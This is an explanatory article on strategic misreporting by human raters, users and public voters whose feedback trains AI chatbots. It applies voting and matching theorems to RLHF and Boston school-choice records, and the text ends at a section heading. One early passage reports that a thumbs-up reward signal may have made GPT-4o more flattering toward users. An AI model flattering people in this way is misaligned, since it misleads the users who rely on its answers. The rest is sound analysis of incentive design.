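# Strategic misreporting of preferences when AI developers ask people for their values

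## How AI developers ask people what they value, and what counts as misreporting

Developers of AI chatbots depend on other people's judgement to decide how their models should behave. They pay workers to compare answers, collect ratings from users, watch public rankings, and sometimes invite the public to propose or vote on rules. Each participant has a small influence on how a model answers many other people, and a participant who cares about the result can sometimes get more of what they want by answering untruthfully. This is called strategic misreporting, and economists have studied it for decades in elections, auctions and the systems that assign pupils to schools. Researchers know much less about it in AI, where there are more steps between a person's response and a model's behaviour, and those steps are harder to observe.

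### Four routes from people to models

Hired raters supplied the comparisons for the early systems and still supply many today. Here, "rater" means anyone, paid or not, whose comparisons or ratings of model answers a developer uses; papers also call them "labelers" or "annotators". In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) list Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge among the places where researchers have found hired raters. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, mentions workers from data-work platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

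Ordinary users also rate answers, mostly by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes these clicks as one way of teaching models to apply the Model Spec, the company's published principles for model behaviour. The company's update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists that signal among several changes that together may have made the model more flattering. Users also have influence without any training on their clicks, because OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of them and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that its training mix may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation and Anthropic's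 own products among the company's data sources.

Public voting sites rank chatbots. On Arena, the best known, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes affect models partly through the resulting rankings, which developers use to choose between versions and to advertise the winner. But each vote is also a comparison like any other, and in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) discusses Arena alongside hired raters and ChatGPT users as a way of collecting preferences.

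The remaining route is public value input, a consultation in which members of the public propose or vote on rules for an AI system. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles and its judgements replace human comparisons. In the original version, the developer writes the list. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen for its representativeness or a similar quality picks the principles. A vote on a principle may therefore have more influence than a vote on an answer, because the model applies the principle to comparisons that no person reviews.

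### From a comparison to a trained model

Hired raters compare a model's answers, and developers usually train the model on those comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is now one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training on text, but it is the part where individual people's preferences most visibly affect the model.

First, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for example by majority vote. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, only one evaluator judges each prompt, so there are no choices to combine at this stage. The developer then fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot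 to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the trained model's way of choosing answers a policy.

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(a rater picks A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability of picking A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or roughly 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by looking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. If ten of those 73 had reported B despite preferring A, the split would be 63 to 37 and the gap would drop to about 0.53.

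Real training sets usually contain very many pairs of answers, with only one or a few judgements of each pair. The reward model, usually a neural network, generalises from these to answers that nobody has rated, so a rater's choice on one prompt also shifts scores on other prompts. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the standard method assumes all the choices reflect a single underlying reward function, apart from noise. When raters' preferences actually differ, fitting one model to all of them in effect combines those preferences by a rule the developer may not have chosen deliberately. Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still depend on what the raters reported.

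### Mechanisms, and when honesty pays

In economics, a mechanism is a fixed rule that turns what participants report into an outcome, such as an election rule or a procedure for assigning school places. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine-learning systems, including RLHF, are also mechanisms because their training objectives act as implicit rules for combining people's preferences.

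Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which misreporting works under one rule for combining ratings but not under another. Three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest and the developer takes the average, the result is 5. The person who wanted a 3 can bring the result closer to 3 by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 4. If the developer instead takes the median, the middle of the three ratings, reporting 0 makes no difference because the median is 6 either way.

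The two people who wanted a 6 may notice the third person's misreport and answer 9 each. The average of 0, 9 and 9 is 6, as they wanted, and the third person cannot go lower than 0. Nobody can now get a result they prefer by changing only their own answer. The final rating looks reasonable, but all three reports are false, and a developer who later used them to study how people differ would wrongly conclude that the three are sharply polarised.

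In economists' terms, a misreport is a report that differs from the participant's true preference, whatever the reason. It is strategic if the participant makes it to get a better outcome by their true preferences. A mechanism is manipulable if some participant can gain by misreporting in at least one situation, and strategy-proof if no participant ever can, whatever the others report. The average is manipulable, but the median is strategy-proof in this setting. For example, if a participant's honest rating is 3 and the other two ratings are 5 and 8, the median is 5. Any report from 0 to 5 leaves the median at 5, and any report above 5 moves it further from 3.

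The guarantee assumes that each person wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. It does not extend to votes among several options in general, where no reasonable rule is immune to strategic misreporting.

Participants who coordinate their reports form a bloc. A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no set of participants can gain by misreporting together, which is stricter than requiring that nobody can gain by misreporting alone. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, nobody gains by bidding untruthfully alone, but the two highest bidders can agree that the weaker one will bid very low and then split what the winner saves.

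Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply these definitions to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater has a true reward function, which scores answers by how much the rater values them, and the rater's utility is the trained policy's expected score under that function. An honest rater chooses between answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the true function implies, while a strategic rater chooses as though a different function were the true one. A training method is strategy-proof if choosing honestly gives every rater at least as much expected utility as any other way of choosing, whatever data the others supply. The measure of the overall outcome is social welfare, the average of all raters' true utilities from the policy.

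Utility here depends on the policy because a rater with an agenda cares about what the chatbot will say, not the scores used along the way. Honesty is a property of a rater's whole pattern of choices. When two answers' scores differ by 1, an honest rater still picks the less-liked one 27% of the time, so a single odd choice doesn't prove misreporting.

Few practical systems could be strategy-proof, so researchers also measure how far a mechanism falls short. An and Du define regret, a measure from the study of auctions, as the most a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A mechanism is strategy-proof if every participant's regret is always zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly call a method approximately strategy-proof if no rater can gain more than some small amount by misreporting.

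### Other ways to be wrong

Many false or empty reports are probably not strategic. A tired worker who always clicks the left-hand answer to finish sooner is careless. Someone who thinks 1 is the top mark on a ten-point scale has made an honest mistake, which a clearer instruction would fix.

Other people have no real opinion to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no view on, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some RLHF data consist of such "non-attitudes" and report signs of this in two feedback datasets. These answers are not strictly misreports, because there is no true preference for them to differ from. Ghafouri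 and colleagues distinguish them from preferences that people form on the spot, which carry some information but change with the wording, and from cases where raters interpret the same question differently. For example, two raters may both answer sincerely when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Sabotage also differs from strategic misreporting. A vandal who flips ratings for fun does deliberate harm but has no stake in which policy results. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate their problem from earlier work on adversarial corruption, in which an attacker tampers with some fraction of the data and the remedy is a statistical method that tolerates bad data. Changing the counting rule can remove a strategic rater's reason to lie, but a vandal never had that reason.

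A borderline case of strategic misreporting occurs when a participant slightly distorts a report because they wrongly believe that doing so can help them under the mechanism in use.

A thumbs-down on a good answer looks the same in the data whether it came from boredom, confusion, malice or calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to sort responses by consistency, meaning whether the rater gives the same answer a week later or when the question is worded differently. This is a sensible test for whether raters have an opinion at all, but it could easily backfire as a test for strategic misreporting. Someone who has decided to mark down every answer that favours a certain policy will be consistent, so removing inconsistent raters would give that person a larger share of the data.

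### Whose preference is the true one

All of these definitions use the term "true preference", but in AI training it is often unclear what that refers to. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, so that their view counts because they represent a wider population.

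Coyne's main example of raters acting as an extension of the researchers is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants for agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. A true report here is the one the researchers would have given. In Anthropic's early RLHF work on helpfulness and harmlessness, by contrast, the researchers "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" and did not filter workers by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating raters as evidence, which makes a true report the rater's honest best estimate. If the question is whether most people would find a joke offensive, a rater who finds it funny may still have to answer yes. Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably treats participants as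 both authorities and evidence. To the extent that participants have authority, a true report is what they themselves want.

Whether a rating is a misreport therefore depends on the rater's role. A worker hired to apply a company's guidelines on medical questions misreports if they find the guidelines too lax and mark permitted answers as harmful. A member of a citizens' panel with authority over the rules who does the same is voting sincerely, and would misreport only by guessing at what the company wanted to hear. Developers do not always make the role clear. Coyne cites the InstructGPT instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether raters should judge by company policy, community standards or personal conviction. Lambert also asks whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values. Where the developer has not settled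 this, some apparent misreporting results from an unclear question.

A participant's role also determines what a developer can check. The developer's reference answers make sense for checking raters who apply its guidelines, and agreement among raters is informative on matters of fact. Coyne argues that neither check suits people with authority, who are supposed to differ from the developer and from one another. Lies about preferences are therefore hardest to detect among participants whose own wishes are meant to count.

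### Four conditions for expecting it

Strategic misreporting takes some effort, and people will usually not do it unless four conditions hold. The first is that they care about the outcome. A worker comparing two recipes for lentil soup has no reason to lie, but might have one when the answers concern abortion or a former employer. Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine raters who systematically misreport their preferences so that a language model repeats narratives they favour.

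Participants also need to know how their reports count, but rough knowledge is enough, since anyone can work out that a 0 lowers an average. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters who do not know the rule, or one another's preferences, may have less incentive to manipulate, but compare relying on this ignorance to security through obscurity in computing. In RLHF, it is fairly hard for participants to see how their choices count, but it is easier on a site that asks which of two chatbots is better, or in a consultation that asks people to agree or disagree with a proposed rule.

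A rater's influence also depends on whether they act alone or in a group. In the earlier example of 100 raters, one defector narrows the gap between the two scores from 0.99 to 0.94, which is hardly worth the trouble, while ten nearly halve it. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which a single strategic rater does great damage. Online, one person may also act as a group by opening several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues mention a separate property for this, false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can benefit from taking part more than once under different names.

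The last condition is a low risk of detection. Hired raters can lose their work if a developer compares their answers with reference labels, which probably deters much steering, at least on questions that have such labels. An anonymous user who clicks a thumbs-down button risks almost nothing, but a single click also has almost no effect. The conditions are easiest to meet when an organised group with a strong interest takes part in an open vote decided by a simple count.

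## What the theorems say about honest reporting in votes and in matching

Early voting theorists mostly trusted voters to be honest, or made them promise to be. The thirteenth-century mystic Ramon Llull described elections in which voters had to swear to vote sincerely. When critics objected that voters could manipulate his points system, the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men" (quoted in Menton and Singh, *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, 2018).

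In the 1970s, researchers proved that any voting rule people would want to use for choosing among three or more options can reward voters for misreporting their preferences, so Borda could not have answered his critics by proposing a better rule. In school matching, however, there is a procedure that makes it safe for every applicant to report honestly. How much an AI developer can borrow from that procedure depends on whether choosing a model's behaviour is more like holding a vote or handing out school places.

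### Votes among three or more options

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose voters may submit any ranking of the options, and the rule picks exactly one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, the rule is either manipulable or dictatorial. Under a dictatorial rule, one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, whatever everyone else reports.

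*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, illustrates manipulation with three voters and three options, a, b and c. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earliest letter. One voter puts a first, another puts b first, and the third prefers c to b and b to a. If the third voter is honest, all three options tie and a wins, which is the worst result for that voter. If the third voter puts b first instead, b wins.

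Other ways of counting votes have the same problem. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) uses only three voters to show that a rule cannot be strategy-proof if it elects the option that beats each of the others by majority whenever there is one. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the true rankings are a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so no option beats both of the others. Suppose the rule picks a. The voter with the ranking b-c-a likes a least, and can report c-b-a instead. Now c beats both a and b, so the rule must elect c, which this voter prefers to a. If the rule had picked b or c, one of the other voters could have gained by misreporting in the same way.

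Replacing the rankings with stars, points or sliders doesn't help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general theorem that covers any procedure in which people's chosen actions together determine an outcome. Unless the procedure is trivial, it cannot guarantee that every participant, whatever they want, has an action that is best regardless of what the others do.

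A voter's menu is the set of options that the voter could make win by changing their own ballot while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when an honest ballot always gets each voter the best option on their menu. A dictator's menu contains every option that can win, and everyone else's contains only one. In a majority vote between two options, a voter's menu contains both when the other votes are evenly split, and only one otherwise. When three or more options can win and voters may have any preferences, the theorem means that no way of sharing influence among several voters keeps honesty best for all of them.

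The theorem guarantees only that somebody can gain by misreporting in some situation. It doesn't establish how often such situations occur, and a single ballot in a very large vote rarely changes the outcome. The exemption for votes between two options is also less useful in AI training than it appears. When a rater compares two answers, the choice changes the scores of other answers too, so RLHF needs its own analysis.

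### Letting chance decide

The theorem as stated does not cover rules that use chance, where the ballots determine a probability for each option and a lottery then picks the winner. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out how much chance helps. By his strict test for manipulation, a rule fails if a voter could raise their expected utility by lying under even one set of utilities that fits their true ranking.

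Some rules are strategy-proof. One draws a ballot at random and elects the option at the top of it. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Flipping a coin to choose between these two rules is also strategy-proof.

Gibbard considered all of them unattractive and proved that nothing much better exists. Every strategy-proof rule of this type is a lottery over simpler rules, and each of those either lets only one voter's ballot count or allows only two fixed options to win. A rule that counts only one ballot need not be a dictatorship, since it could give that voter's favourite a 60% chance and their second choice 40%. If the developer also insists that an option never wins when everyone prefers the same other option to it, and there are three or more options, only lotteries over dictators are left. If all voters must also have equal influence, the only remaining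 rule is to draw a ballot from a hat, which is usually called uniform random dictatorship.

A developer who used this rule to choose a principle for a chatbot would get honest ballots, but the result could go against a large majority. If 900 of 1,000 participants wanted the same principle, there would still be a 10% chance of adopting a different one, and a single participant with an eccentric view would have a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the principle for everyone. The rule is also bad at finding compromises, because an option that everybody ranks second never wins, however much they dislike each other's favourites.

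This weakness gives groups a reason to misreport even though individuals have none. Suppose two voters each value their own favourite at 10, a shared second choice at 9 and the other's favourite at 0. If both vote honestly, each has an expected utility of 5. If both name the second choice, each gets 9 for certain, so uniform random dictatorship isn't group strategy-proof. Their agreement is fragile, though, because either voter could raise their expected utility to 9.5 by going back to an honest ballot.

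Other strategy-proof lotteries give only somewhat more weight to majorities. Brandt, Lederer and Romen prove that none can guarantee a probability above 2/m to an option that beats every other by majority, where m is the number of options. With ten options that is 20%. Choosing a shortlist instead of a single winner doesn't help much. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) again arrives at random dictatorship for voters who judge a shortlist by its expected utility, and finds a somewhat wider range of strategy-proof rules only under narrower assumptions about how they do so. Conitzer and Walsh point out that if a developer later has to pick one item from the shortlist, the original impossibility applies to the whole procedure.

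A more promising approach is to ask which voters would want to lie. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies a rule that elects an option outright if no more than k voters put something else first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. Suppose there are ten voters and k = 1. If eight put A first, one puts B first and one puts C first, A has an 80% chance and the others 10% each. The supporter of B, who likes A second best, could make A certain by putting it first. If this voter values B, A and C at 10, 4 and 0, an honest vote is worth 4.2 in expectation and a lie is worth 4. If the voter values A at 7 instead, an honest vote is worth 6.6 and a lie is worth 7. The rule therefore gives people no reason to lie if they care much more about their first choice than their second. Lederer also proves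 a limit on rules that never elect an option everyone likes less than some other option. If some voters are nearly indifferent between their top two options, no such rule can be both strategy-proof for them and much more decisive than drawing a random ballot.

### Limiting what people can want

The impossibility result assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. With such preferences, no one gains by misreporting when the median is chosen, as with the three people rating an answer from 0 to 10.

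Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules that work in this setting. Each of n voters reports only their favourite point, called their peak. The organiser adds n − 1 ballots chosen in advance, and the result is the median of all the ballots. These are the only rules based on reported peaks that are strategy-proof, treat voters alike, and never pick a point that everyone likes less than another.

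A developer can change how the vote is decided by choosing where to put the fixed ballots. Say three people are choosing how freely a chatbot should give medical advice, from 0 for never to 10 for always, and there are two fixed ballots. With one at 0 and the other at 10, the result is the ordinary median of the three people's peaks. With both at 0, it is the lowest of the three peaks, so the most cautious person decides. With both at 2, the result stays at 2 unless all three want to move in the same direction. For example, peaks of 1, 6 and 8 leave it at 2, while peaks of 5, 6 and 8 move it to 5. A company could therefore build a cautious default into the vote without giving anybody a reason to lie.

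The median still works with fixed ballots because a voter can pull the result only away from their own peak. The same reasoning covers groups, since pushing the result up would require at least one person whose peak is at or below it to report something higher, and that person would lose. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) confirms that strategy-proofness and group strategy-proofness are equivalent on single-peaked preferences. However, *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) notes that with three or more voters the median is not "obviously" strategy-proof, a stricter standard that concerns how easily people can see that honesty is best.

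All of this depends on people having single-peaked preferences, which they may not have on questions about AI. For example, someone might want a chatbot either to argue a position on abortion openly or to refuse the topic, and dislike a balanced summary more than both. Conitzer and Walsh observe that an organiser gains nothing by discarding ballots that aren't single-peaked, because this only forces people with other preferences to misreport them.

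Model behaviour also varies on more than one scale. Moulin described an extension to two dimensions as difficult. If people's preferences on each scale don't depend on the others, no individual can gain by misreporting when a separate median is taken on each, but someone may want a chatbot to be blunt only if it is also cautious. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) reviews research beyond the single line. Non-dictatorial strategy-proof rules still exist where the options have a suitable order or a median structure, but loops among the options restrict these rules, and sufficiently varied preferences can leave only dictatorial ones.

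A different restriction fits consultations that ask people to approve or disapprove of proposals. Menton and Singh, citing work by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, report that approval voting is immune to strategic misreporting if each voter divides the options into good and bad and has no preference within either group. The guarantee no longer holds if people like some of the acceptable options more than others.

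### Charging people for their influence

Auctions avoid the problem in another way, by using payments. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, participants state what each option is worth to them, the organiser picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes everyone else. Here are the true values, in dollars, that three people place on three options.

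| Participant | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Farah | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 10 |

Option B wins. Without Dana, the others would have chosen C and got 10 between them, but from B they get 9, so Dana pays 1 and gains 3 overall. If Dana claims that A is worth 13, A wins with a total of 14. The others then get 1 instead of 10, so Dana pays 9 for something worth 9 and gains nothing. In general, a participant's value minus their payment equals the total value to everyone minus an amount they cannot influence. Each person therefore does best when the organiser knows the true total.

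This calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whichever option wins and however much they have already paid. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) drops this assumption and proves that, with at least three options and enough variety in how people value money, the only mechanisms that meet its five conditions are dictatorships with prices fixed in advance. In public consultations, charging citizens for influence on an AI system's values would also favour people with money to spend, which would probably discredit the result.

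### Three students and three schools

School systems usually cannot charge for places, yet some have made it safe for students to rank schools honestly. For example, say three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Students 1 and 2 rank them X, Y, Z, and student 3 ranks them Y, X, Z. School X gives student 1 top priority, and Y puts student 2 ahead of student 3.

The Boston mechanism makes each round's assignments final. If everyone is honest, student 1 gets X and student 3 gets Y in the first round. X rejects student 2, who applies to Y in the second round and finds it full, despite having priority there over student 3. Student 2 is left with Z. If student 2 had ranked Y first, Y would have compared students 2 and 3 in the first round and taken student 2.

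Deferred acceptance also starts with everyone applying to their first choice, but the schools hold applicants provisionally. X holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while Y holds student 3. Student 2 then applies to Y, which holds student 2 instead and rejects student 3. Student 3 applies to X, is rejected, and ends up at Z.

| Procedure and student 2's ranking | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
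|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, honest | X | Z | Y |
| Boston, Y ranked first | X | Y | Z |
| Deferred acceptance, honest | X | Y | Z |

Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe the usual incentive to misreport under the Boston mechanism. A family can rationally rank its second choice first if its favourite school is very popular and the second choice is nearly as good and easier to get into.

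Under deferred acceptance, trying for a popular school first doesn't weaken an applicant's claim on the next one, because no school finalizes its admissions until the process ends. It is less clear that a failed application can't hurt the applicant indirectly, by setting off a chain of rejections that sends a rival with higher priority to the applicant's second choice. An example adapted from Che and colleagues has three new students, Ana, Ben and Cem, and three schools, P, Q and R, with one place each. Ana and Ben rank the schools P, Q, R, and Cem ranks them Q, P, R. School P's priority order is Cem, Ana, Ben, and school Q's is Ben, Ana, Cem.

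Ana applies to school P and beats Ben. Ben moves to Q and displaces Cem, who moves to P and displaces Ana. Ana then competes with Ben for Q, loses, and ends at R. Skipping P and going straight to Q, where she has priority over Cem, would not have helped her. She would have displaced Cem, who would have gone to P and displaced Ben, who would then have displaced her at Q. The order in which students apply does not affect the final assignment. The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that honesty is the best strategy for the side that applies, as Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022) note in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*.

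Schools have no such guarantee. Suppose two students apply to two schools with one place each. The students have different first choices, and each school prefers the student who applied to the other. If everyone is honest, both students get their first choice and both schools get their second. But if one school pretends that its applicant is unacceptable, that student applies to the other school, which releases the student it was holding. The released student then applies to the school that lied, which gets the student it wanted. In many public systems this matters little because, as Meisner and von Wangenheim point out, local law sets the schools' priorities, but colleges that choose their own students can act strategically.

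Deferred acceptance is group strategy-proof only in the weak sense that no group of students can misreport and all get better schools. A group can still misreport so that some members gain and none lose. Ana, for example, ends at R whatever she does. If she ranks R first, she never sets off the chain of rejections, so Ben and Cem get their first choices, P and Q. Ana loses nothing, so a friendship or a small bribe would be reason enough for her to lie. A rival procedure called top trading cycles, in which students in effect swap their priorities, prevents schemes like this too. But it would give Ben the place at P even though Ana has priority over him there, and Che and colleagues suggest that parents' reluctance to accept such violations is one reason school systems rarely use it.

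### Why a shared model is more like a vote

The impossibility does not apply to school matching because each student can get a different school. Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, make this precise by treating voting and school choice as the same kind of problem, in which a mechanism gives every participant an "object" and a constraint limits which combinations are possible. The constraint in school choice is the number of places, while in a vote it is that everybody has to receive the same object. Root and Ahn derive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from this setup and say that requiring a common outcome creates "maximal tension between efficiency and incentives".

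In matching, several students can each have a menu of schools, and one student's choice often leaves the others' menus unchanged. In a vote, everyone shares the same outcome, so whatever one person chooses from a menu goes to everyone else too.

A developer who trains one model on everybody's comparisons, or adopts one set of principles after a public vote, is in the voting situation. Deferred acceptance can't be used because there are no separate places for people to hold provisionally. As with any voting rule, the developer can only limit the preferences people may have, charge for influence, rely heavily on chance, or accept some manipulability.

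Root and Ahn assume that participants care only about the object they themselves receive. This is a reasonable simplification for school places, though families do think about classmates, but it poorly describes people who want to change what a chatbot tells others. The raters whom Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine would gain little from a private copy of the chatbot that repeated their favoured narratives only to them.

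The contrast between private and shared outcomes has exceptions in both directions. The median gives everyone the same result, yet it resists manipulation by groups better than deferred acceptance does. Private outcomes don't always help much. When people must be paired as roommates, or can receive bundles of several items, Root and Ahn find that the only efficient and group strategy-proof mechanisms are sequential dictatorships, in which people take turns choosing from what is left. The argument from shared outcomes is strongest when there are three or more options, preferences vary, and the options don't fall on a natural scale. Many disputes about how an AI should behave probably meet these conditions.

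### What changes if everyone has their own model

Personalisation removes the problem for choices that affect nobody else. If each user sets how formal or talkative their own assistant is, every combination of settings is possible, so everyone can have what they ask for. Nobody has a reason to claim to like long answers when they prefer short ones.

The incentive to misreport comes back if a developer offers only a few versions, perhaps because each one needs its own testing and maintenance. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2024) analyses a similar choice outside AI, in which an organiser selects a set of shared options and each person uses their favourite from it. Every option offered must attract a minimum number of users, and the organiser must not leave out an option that a large enough group would prefer to everything offered. With three to six possible options, no mechanism that treats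 people alike and always meets these requirements is strategy-proof. The proof uses a population just too small to sustain two options. For example, if each option needs at least three users and there are five people, the organiser can offer only one option, and choosing it is an ordinary vote.

Even if a developer could offer unlimited versions of a model, it would still have to decide what no version may do, such as help with weapons or argue for a political party. Participants may also care a great deal about what other people's assistants are allowed to say. The same theorems apply to votes on these limits as to votes on a single model.

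Personalisation can discourage lying when one report affects both a private setting and a shared one. Suppose 100 users each report how cautious they want their assistant to be, from 0 to 10. Each assistant follows its own user's report, and the developer uses the average as the default for newcomers. One user wants 3, and the other 99 report an average of 6. If this user reports honestly, the default is 5.97. Reporting 0 lowers it only to 5.94 and leaves the user with an assistant three points away from what they want. Few people would accept that on their own account, but it wouldn't deter someone who opens a spare account only to influence the default, because they don't need that account's assistant to suit them.

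## Field records of gaming in schools, courses and hospitals whose rules rewarded it

Schools, universities and hospitals have run manipulable mechanisms for decades. Their records provide evidence of whether people actually game such mechanisms, which the theorems don't establish. The records contain the rankings people submitted but almost never their true rankings, so each study needs a way to tell a strategic list from an honest one.

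### Boston's parents and the Lyndon school

Boston used the Boston mechanism, which makes first-choice assignments final, to place more than 75,000 students between 1999 and 2005 (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008, *Leveling the Playing Field*). The city's 2004 school guide made the incentive to misreport public by telling parents who wanted a better chance at their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes this advice along with minutes and emails from the West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer group of about 180 members that met before each admissions season.

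In its October 2003 minutes, the group recommended two tactics. A family could choose a school it liked that few others wanted and rank it first, or it could gamble by ranking a popular school first and a "safe" one second. Following this advice took some research. In January 2005 one parent wanted to rank the Philbrick school second but worried that it had become too popular for that to work. Another member replied with the number of people known to be ranking it first, a guess at how many younger siblings would take places there, and conflicting results from two earlier years.

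School officials doubted at first that parents behaved this way. When the economists met them in 2003, the officials named the Lyndon as the most popular elementary school. The economists asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, and the officials said of course not, because families couldn't get in without priority.

The city then handed over its records, which for 2001–02 covered 3,326 applicants to elementary school, 5,429 to middle school and 6,380 to high school. Each applicant could list up to five schools. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for rankings that tactics could explain but true preferences could not. An oversubscribed school, one with more first-choice applicants than seats, fills in the first round, so ranking it second wastes a place on the list. At elementary level, 53% of applicants put an oversubscribed school first, but only 36% put one second.

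That drop is weak evidence of misreporting, since a family might honestly prefer one excellent distant school and then the ordinary one nearby. Data from individual schools are better evidence.

| School | Priority for neighbours | Seats | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyndon | Yes | 50 | 151 | 45 | 30 |
| Quincy | Yes | 112 | 187 | 35 | 28 |
| Hernandez | No | 42 | 115 | 84 | 90 |
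| Timilty (middle school) | No | 263 | 618 | 536 | 388 |

Far fewer families ranked the Lyndon and the Quincy second than first. At the other schools in the Lyndon's zone, the number fell much less, from 839 to 655. It is hard to see how honest rankings would put a school first so often and second so rarely. The economists also compared the Lyndon with Young Achievers, a school of similar quality a six-minute drive away. Fewer than 5% of the families who ranked the Lyndon first put Young Achievers second, and no family that ranked Young Achievers first put the Lyndon second.

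The Hernandez and the Timilty took applicants from the whole city. Ranking either school second was just as hopeless, yet hundreds of families did it. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents who want a local school hear how the system works from neighbours with older children, while parents considering citywide schools lack that source. If so, many families had learned a local rule of thumb without understanding the mechanism behind it.

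### What a bad list cost

Some families made the mistake of listing oversubscribed schools as both their first and second choices. In 2001–02, 391 elementary applicants did this with only a lottery number to help them at their first choice. Of these, 38% got their first choice, 33% got a school lower on their list and 29% got no school they had listed. Among the 1,035 middle school applicants who did the same, 34% got no school they had listed.

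A family with a private school in reserve might reasonably take that risk. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the children who got no school on their list but stayed in the public system, 66 of the 115 at elementary level. The city sent these children to the nearest school with space, which was usually worse than any they had listed. The high school applicants in this group could have ranked first a neighbourhood school where, on average, 47% of students passed the state reading test, but they went to schools where 25% did.

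The economists also reran the assignment to see whether a better list would have helped. Among 159 elementary applicants without a place, 64% would have got into a school they had already listed if they had removed the oversubscribed schools from the top of their list. Most needed to remove only one school, so a little advice would have been enough. But the economists changed one family's list at a time, so these families might not all have gained if they had all changed their lists together.

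The statistics that school districts like to publish showed none of this. In the same year, 78% of Boston's elementary applicants got their stated first choice, partly because many families had already given up on the schools they couldn't get into.

### Sincere and sophisticated families

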